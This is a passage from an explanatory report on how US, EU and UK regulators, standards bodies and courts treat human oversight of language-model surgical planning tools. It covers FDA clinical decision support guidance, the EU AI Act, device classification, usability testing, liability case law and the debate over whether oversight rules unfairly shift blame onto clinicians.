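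Software could help with that search. In *Use of a large language model integrated within the electronic medical record*, Miranti, Keyes and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o-mini on records of possible surgical site infections. It found all the infections and reduced manual screening by 66%, but it correctly cleared only 69.4% of patients without an infection. Staff still have to confirm each infection and check whether the plan contributed to it, for example by leaving out an antibiotic dose.

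Each report should include the log entry and the information the model received, so that reports can be compared. As with the TruDi reports, a count of incidents means little unless the hospital knows how many plans each version produced.

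## What do regulators and courts expect of human oversight?

Regulators expect clinicians to be able to understand, question and reject a plan, but they rarely ask for proof that clinicians catch its errors. US law exempts some advice software from medical device rules if a clinician can review the basis of its advice. EU law will require manufacturers to design high-risk AI so that people can oversee it, and hospitals to assign competent staff to oversee it. Few courts have ruled on medical AI, and no published ruling appears to concern a surgical plan written by a language model. Lawyers therefore have to reason from general negligence and product liability law.

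### When is advice software a medical device in the US?

If software is a medical device, the FDA can require evidence before it goes on sale and reports of problems afterwards. If it isn't, the FDA doesn't review it, and checking it is left to hospitals and clinicians. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress exempted software that meets all four of these conditions:

1. It is not intended to acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or patterns or signals from sensors.
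2. It is intended to display, analyse or print medical information, such as symptoms, test results or guidelines.
3. It is intended to support a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment, or to give them recommendations.
4. It is intended to let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

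FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out the agency's current interpretation of these conditions. The FDA issued it on 6 January 2026 and reissued it on 29 January. The January revision replaced a 2022 version, as Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains. It changed the FDA's interpretation but not the law, and such guidance isn't binding.

The revision is more lenient towards software that gives a single recommendation. The FDA still considers a specific directive, rather than a list of options, to fail the third condition. But it no longer intends to enforce device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Surgeons often disagree about the best plan, so the developer of a surgical planner could struggle to show that only one option was appropriate.

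The FDA illustrates the policy with pairs of similar products. The examples below come from the guidance as transcribed in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026). The examples in the left-hand column are for cases where only one recommendation is appropriate.

| FDA doesn't intend to enforce device rules | FDA regulates it as a device | What makes the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends a care pathway for chronic low back pain, such as referral to a spine surgeon | Does the same for acute back pain after an injury | Urgency |
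| Suggests a diagnosis from a radiologist's written findings | Also analyses the image | Image analysis |
| Estimates the risk of complications 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | Predicts death during surgery from near-real-time measurements, to guide immediate action | Urgency and continuous measurement |
| Recommends an antibiotic from symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics | Also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection | Signal analysis |

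The rule on images depends on the type of input, not on how dangerous the plan is. A language model can meet the first condition if it reads a radiologist's report, but not if it reads the scan itself. Yet a report that names the wrong vertebra could lead to the same wrong operation as a misread scan.

The FDA doesn't consider software for critical, time-sensitive decisions to meet the fourth condition, because a clinician with no time to check the advice has to rely on it. At a public briefing, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), FDA officials added that being used in acute care doesn't by itself make software a device, and that predicting harm within 24 hours doesn't always fail the condition. Software that advises on the next step of an operation would usually fail two conditions, because it analyses the camera picture and the surgeon may have only seconds to decide.

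### What counts as being able to review the advice?

The FDA recommends that developers explain the software in plain language. Clinicians should be able to find out which patients it is for, what information it needs, how the developers built and tested it, and how well it performed. For each patient, the software should also show the facts behind its recommendation and flag missing or unexpected data. The most important information should come first, so that clinicians aren't overwhelmed.

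FDA officials said at the briefing that a language model can meet this condition if it sufficiently enables independent review. For a surgical planner, that could mean linking each recommendation to a chart entry and a guideline passage. Links help only if they lead to the right place, and they often didn't in the antibiotic test that Omnicuris described.

Clinicians can also miss errors in recommendations they are able to review. The gallbladder surgeons could see the image each suggestion was based on and still accepted most of the wrong ones. The FDA recognises automation bias and says that urgency makes it worse. But officials said at the briefing that the agency has no specific recommendations on which usability tests would show that software meets the fourth condition. If it has doubts, it may ask a developer for test results. A developer could therefore conclude that a planner is exempt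 without measuring how many bad plans clinicians reject.

### Has the FDA authorised a language-model device?

The FDA has cleared at least one product that its maker says uses a language model, but it doesn't plan surgery. According to the law firm McGuireWoods, UpDoc announced in June 2026 that the FDA had cleared what the company calls the first medical software with patient-facing language models. The software helps adults with type 2 diabetes follow an insulin plan.

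FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* describes software that follows a plan written by a clinician. The clinician chooses the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the blood glucose targets and the rule for adjusting the dose. The patient reports readings by voice or text, and the software calculates the next instruction from the clinician's settings. FDA reviewers do not mention a language model, but they describe separate conversation and clinical services and refer to "deterministic insulin dosing logic", which suggests that the model handles the conversation while fixed rules set the dose.

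The FDA cleared UpDoc by comparing it with an older insulin product, d-Nav. The clearance summary lists clinical studies as "not applicable" and relies on software documentation and tests of whether patients and clinicians could use the product safely. UpDoc is therefore a precedent for products in which a language model does not make treatment decisions, and it provides little evidence of how the FDA would judge a plan written by the model.

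Another product, Cognita Chest X-Ray, uses a vision-language model to interpret X-rays. The FDA gave it breakthrough device designation in March 2026 (Hall, 2026, *Generative Vision Language Model for Chest X-Ray Gets FDA’s Breakthrough Device Designation*). The designation gives a company more contact with the agency and faster review, but not permission to sell the product.

### Changing the model after clearance

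A manufacturer usually needs a new clearance before making a major change to a device. It can avoid this for some changes by getting the FDA to authorise a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes, how the manufacturer will test them and what risks they could create. In its clearance letter to UpDoc, the FDA confirmed that changes consistent with the authorised plan don't need a new submission.

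UpDoc's plan allows the company to add languages, accept glucose readings from new sources, refer to newly approved insulins and raise the maximum dose that a clinician can set. After every change, the software must pass all its automated tests and the dosing logic must remain deterministic. The company must also tell users what has changed.

Such a plan is harder to write for a language model that recommends surgery, because a new version might answer thousands of questions differently and nobody could list all the differences in advance. The manufacturer could instead set limits on the result. For example, it might require that the new version make no more severe errors than the old one on a fixed set of cases, and that surgeons catch at least as large a share of those errors.

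The manufacturer may not control the update, since many medical products run on another company's model. The FDA says the manufacturer must evaluate the finished device, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The agency is asking for ideas on how manufacturers could detect and respond to such updates, for instance through contracts or technical controls. It has also suggested that model developers could voluntarily file information about their models with the FDA for device makers to refer to in their applications.

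### Where the FDA's rules on generative AI stand

The FDA has no separate rules for generative AI devices. Its Digital Health Advisory Committee first met in November 2024 to discuss how to evaluate these devices before sale, manage their risks and monitor them afterwards, according to the FDA's summary. A year later, the committee discussed generative AI for mental health (FDA, *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary*, 2025). Mondaq's *The AI chatbot is in* reports that members worried patients could get worse without a health professional to identify errors and notice cues the device had missed.

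In August 2026, the agency published a discussion paper and asked for comments by 19 October. The paper proposes judging risk on two scales. The first is what the software does, from providing information to acting autonomously, and the second is how serious the consequences of relying on a wrong output would be. A tool that summarises guidelines on gallstones would rank low on the first scale, while a robot that clips the cystic duct by itself would rank high on both.

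Covington points out that the FDA doesn't say how much evidence each level of risk would require or how the scales relate to its existing device classes. The agency also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty about a product before it is sold if the manufacturer monitored it closely afterwards. For surgical plans, patients' safety would then depend partly on that monitoring, so selective feedback from clinicians would be a poor basis for it.

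The paper has 26 questions, including some on agents that carry out several steps by themselves (Lenz, 2026, *Regulating a Moving Target*). It isn't draft guidance, and FDA says on its web page *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* that the paper doesn't address whether the ideas would need new legal powers.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers the design of high-risk systems, and Article 26 covers their use. Under Article 14, the manufacturer has to make it possible for the people overseeing a system to:

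- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it isn't working properly
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop it in a safe state.

Some of these measures can be part of the product, such as a stop button. The hospital carries out others, such as having a second surgeon check certain plans. The measures should match the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting.

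Under Article 26, hospitals must follow the manufacturer's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and stop using it if they have reason to think it presents a risk. Breaking the rules for high-risk systems can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues (2026), in *The EU AI Act*. They cite an EU study in which only 26% of hospital representatives felt ready for the Act.

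The requirement for authority and support goes further than the US test. A hospital that asks a junior doctor to approve 60 plans an hour would struggle to argue that it had provided enough support, even if every plan came with an explanation. Article 14 requires the design to help people remain aware of automation bias, but sets no limit on their error rate. In Qazi's trial, wrong advice from ChatGPT misled physicians who had just completed a course on evaluating such advice.

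### How the Act fits with medical device law

AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, is high-risk under the EU AI Act if device law requires an independent body to assess the device. The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires this for all but the lowest-risk devices. Its Rule 11 puts software that informs diagnosis or treatment in class IIa, the second-lowest of four classes. It moves up to class IIb if the resulting decisions could cause a serious deterioration in health or a surgical intervention, and to class III if they could cause death or irreversible harm. A tool that recommends operations would normally be in class IIb or III, and therefore high-risk under the Act.

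The EU has postponed these duties. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, the date that Dennstädt and colleagues use. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, has moved the date for AI in medical devices and other regulated products to 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Stand-alone systems on the Act's own list of high-risk uses, which includes emergency patient triage, must comply by 2 December 2027. Products on the market before their deadline have a grace period, which generally ends if their design changes significantly.

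Industry groups wanted the AI Act's high-risk requirements to apply to medical devices only through device law, and the European Parliament had proposed a similar change. The final compromise did not adopt it, according to Taylor Wessing's *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*. The trade association MedTech Europe complained in *AI Act deal lands* (2026) that industrial AI had received an exemption while medical devices had not. Manufacturers will have to meet both the high-risk requirements and device law.

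The May 2026 deal also narrowed the definition of a safety component. AI that only assists users or improves performance won't automatically be high-risk if its failure would not endanger health or safety, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus provisional deal announced*. This might help the maker of a tool that schedules operating rooms, but probably not the maker of a surgical planner, because the planner is itself a medical device and a bad plan can injure a patient.

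The Medical Device Regulation already gives patients some protection by requiring manufacturers to reduce risks, including those from errors in use, and to monitor their products after sale. The delay postpones until 2028 the specific duty to design for oversight and the matching duty on hospitals to assign and support the reviewer.

### The UK and the World Health Organization

The UK has no equivalent of the AI Act. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) treats AI with a medical purpose as a medical device. Great Britain's rules follow older EU law, which can put advice software in the lowest risk class, where manufacturers declare that their own products comply. In 2025, the MHRA set up a national commission to advise on new rules for AI in healthcare.

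England's National Health Service has its own safety standards for health software. DCB0129 applies to the manufacturer and DCB0160 to the organisation that uses the software. Both must appoint a registered clinician as clinical safety officer and keep a log of hazards and the measures taken against them. If a hospital lists "surgeon checks the plan" as one of those measures, it has to assess whether that check is enough.

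The World Health Organization's guidance isn't binding. Its *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health* (2021) recommends that humans remain in control of medical decisions and that patients and clinicians help evaluate AI at critical points in its development and use. Its guidance on large multimodal models, first published in 2024, warns about automation bias and calls for independent audits after large-scale release.

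### Applying the rules to three products

The table applies the US and EU rules to three products for gallbladder surgery. The classifications are only likely, because each depends on what the manufacturer says its product is for.

| Product | United States | European Union | What oversight has to make possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| A text tool that suggests an operation from notes and scan reports | Exempt if it meets all four conditions | Class IIb or III; high-risk AI duties from August 2028 | The surgeon can trace the advice to the chart and guidelines, and reject it |
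| A tool that plans the operation from scans | A device, because it analyses images | Class IIb or III; high-risk AI duties from August 2028 | The surgeon can compare the plan with the original scan and correct it |
| A robot that acts on a model's commands | A device | Independent assessment; high-risk AI duties from August 2028 | The surgeon can intervene and stop the robot in a safe state |

The text tool is the hardest to classify in the US. Suppose surgery and waiting are both reasonable for a patient with painful gallstones. A tool that lists both options, with the evidence for each, could be exempt. A tool that outputs only "remove the gallbladder" would fail the third condition, and the FDA's leniency wouldn't apply because more than one option is appropriate. If the gallbladder were infected and the patient needed an immediate decision, even the list could fail the fourth condition.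 In the EU, an outside body would have to assess all these versions before they reached surgeons, including the one that could be exempt from review in the US.

Any mistake in the scan tool's outline would carry over to a route drawn on it, so the manufacturer should show the original scan beside the outline and let the surgeon correct the outline.

Under the EU's Rule 22, devices that diagnose and treat in a closed loop can fall into class III, and a surgical robot that chose its own actions from what it sensed might count as one. Cutting the power may not be enough to meet the requirement for a safe state, for instance if the robot is holding a vessel closed. In the US, the FDA's September 2026 draft guidance on surgical robots leaves out autonomous ones, so a developer would need to agree with the agency on what evidence to provide.

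Regulators look mainly at what a developer intends its product to do, so a general-purpose chatbot doesn't usually become a medical device just because a surgeon asks it for a plan. But under Article 25 of the AI Act, a hospital that turns a general-purpose system into a high-risk one takes on the provider's duties. A hospital could do this by building its own surgical planner on a commercial model.

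### What must a manufacturer prove about the reviewer?

Two international standards, ISO 14971 on risk management and IEC 62366-1 on usability, shape how manufacturers deal with user errors. Neither sets a minimum share of a model's errors that a clinician must catch, but together they make it difficult for manufacturers to rely on a clinician's review without testing that review.

Under ISO 14971, the manufacturer lists what could go wrong, estimates how likely and how serious each harm is, and reduces the risk. It must consider three types of measure in this order: safer design, protective measures such as an automatic dose limit, and information or training for the user. An instruction to "check the plan carefully" is the third type, so a manufacturer should not rely on it to prevent overdoses if the software could block them.

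The manufacturer also has to verify that each measure works. Suppose a planner makes 10 dangerous errors in every 1,000 plans, and the manufacturer claims that surgeons' review will reduce this to one. Surgeons would have to catch 90% of the errors. If they caught 39.4%, as in the gallbladder study, about six would remain.

Under IEC 62366-1, the manufacturer identifies the situations in which using the product could cause harm and tests the product in them with people like its intended users. For a surgical planner, the test should include wrong plans. If every plan in the test is right, the manufacturer can learn whether surgeons know how to use the screen but not whether they can recognise a bad plan.

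These tests are often small. The FDA's guidance on human factors recommends at least 15 people from each group of users. A mistake that 5% of surgeons make would appear in only about 54% of tests with 15 surgeons (1 − 0.95¹⁵). Even if all 15 caught a planted error, the true miss rate could still be as high as 18%, by the same calculation as for harm-free patients. A test of this size works well for finding confusing screens, but establishing a catch rate takes the larger simulations and trials that researchers use to validate a planner.

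### Who is liable for a wrong plan?

A patient who sues a surgeon for negligence usually has to prove that the surgeon gave substandard care and that this caused the injury. Whether the surgeon followed or rejected software's advice doesn't automatically decide whether the surgeon was negligent. In England, for example, courts ask whether a responsible body of doctors would have acted the same way, and whether those doctors' view stands up to logical analysis.

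| What happened | Possible claim against the surgeon | Possible claims against others |
|---|---|---|
| Followed a wrong plan | A careful surgeon would have found the error | The product was defective, or the hospital chose it badly or gave staff too little time to check |
| Rejected a right plan | A careful surgeon would have followed the advice or looked into it | The product presented the advice confusingly, or the hospital failed to train the surgeon |
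| Rejected a wrong plan | Only if the surgeon's own plan was also substandard | The hospital's procedure caused a harmful delay |
| Followed a right plan, but a complication occurred | The surgeon operated badly or didn't explain the risk | A fault in equipment or aftercare |

The law holds surgeons to the standard of a competent surgeon, so missing an error may not be negligent if most competent surgeons would have missed it too. The patient would then have to seek compensation from the manufacturer or the hospital, and might get none if the product wasn't legally defective. But an error that is hard to see before an operation can look obvious afterwards, and the software may have logged that the surgeon approved the plan in eight seconds.

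The standard can also change as AI improves. In *Beyond Automation*, Tambone, Campanozzi and colleagues (2026) use the term "professional exigibility" for the point at which it becomes reasonable to expect a professional to consider a validated AI tool. They propose the concept as a way to analyse when that point is reached, which depends on the jurisdiction. A surgeon who ignored a planner that had reduced deaths in large trials and that most hospitals used would be harder to defend than one who ignored an unproven planner.

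No settled body of case law covers these situations, but courts have ruled on surgical robots and hospital software:

- In *Mracek v. Bryn Mawr Hospital* (2009), a patient sued the maker of the da Vinci robot after it displayed error messages during his prostate surgery. He lost because he had no expert evidence that a defect in the robot had caused his injuries. Patients may have the same problem with a language model, since they can't easily find out why it produced a particular plan.
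- In *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical* (2017), Washington State's Supreme Court held that the manufacturer had to warn the hospital that bought its robot, as well as the surgeon. A planner's manufacturer might likewise have to tell the hospital about known weaknesses, such as poor performance on one type of tumour.
- In *Lowe v. Cerner* (2022), a federal appeals court let a patient pursue a claim that the design of a hospital's ordering software had misled the clinicians who used it. A clinician's involvement therefore doesn't always protect the software company.

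The disputed Texas lawsuits over TruDi, the sinus navigation system, may eventually add to these rulings.

Regulatory approval can also affect who pays when a patient is injured. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court barred many state-law claims against makers of devices that had passed the FDA's most demanding review. Makers of devices cleared by comparison with an existing product generally don't get this protection. If a planner's maker had it, an injured patient might be able to sue only the surgeon and the hospital.

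European patients may find it easier to sue the manufacturer. A new EU directive treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The patient doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. If technical complexity makes a defect too difficult to prove, a court can presume there was one, provided the patient shows that it is likely. The European Commission has withdrawn a separate proposal on liability for AI, so claims against doctors and hospitals still depend on each country's law.

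Fear of liability could influence how surgeons review plans. In 2021, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer asked 2,000 US adults to judge hypothetical physicians whose treatment decisions had harmed a patient. Respondents judged physicians more reasonable if they had accepted an AI's recommendation of standard care, but rejecting a recommendation of unusual care gave no similar protection. These were survey answers rather than verdicts, but they suggest that surgeons have a legal reason to accept conventional advice even when a patient needs something else. Recording the reason for an override, such as a scan that the model never received, gives the surgeon some protection.

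### Do oversight rules blame the wrong person?

Critics argue that oversight rules can make a clinician responsible for errors they had little chance of detecting. Madeleine Elish, a researcher who studies technology and society, calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's comparison, the human operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and the company behind it.

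Suppose a surgeon has 30 plans to approve before the day's operations. The hospital chose the software, the manufacturer decided what the summary would leave out, and neither gave the surgeon time to open the charts. If a plan omits an instruction about a blood thinner and the patient bleeds, the surgeon's signature is the easiest evidence for an investigator to find. The surgeon's sign-off may also have helped get the software adopted, because the manufacturer could describe the software's output as advice that a doctor always checks.

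In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 policies and concluded that people are generally unable to perform the oversight required of them. Requiring it can therefore make a faulty system look safe. Green proposes that before using an algorithm, an organisation should have to justify its use and show evidence that the planned oversight works. His examples come from government, but the same requirement could apply to a hospital or a manufacturer.

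Defenders of oversight reply that people do more than catch errors. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists other roles, such as explaining a decision, protecting a person's dignity and taking responsibility. A patient who doubts that she needs surgery can ask her surgeon to explain the plan, and the surgeon can refuse to operate. If no named person made the decision, the hospital, the manufacturer and the model's developer could each blame the others. Personal responsibility may also lead surgeons to check more carefully, although the studies of automation bias did not test this directly.

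This reply is a persuasive reason to keep a named decision-maker, but it doesn't justify holding that person liable for every error. Tambone and colleagues argue that meaningful oversight requires competence and independence, not just a human's presence. The power to refuse means little if the surgeon lacks the chart, the time to read it or a practical alternative to the plan. Responsibility could instead depend on what each party controls. The surgeon would answer for a careless review, the hospital for the time and staffing it provided, and the manufacturer for any claim that surgeons could catch its product's errors.
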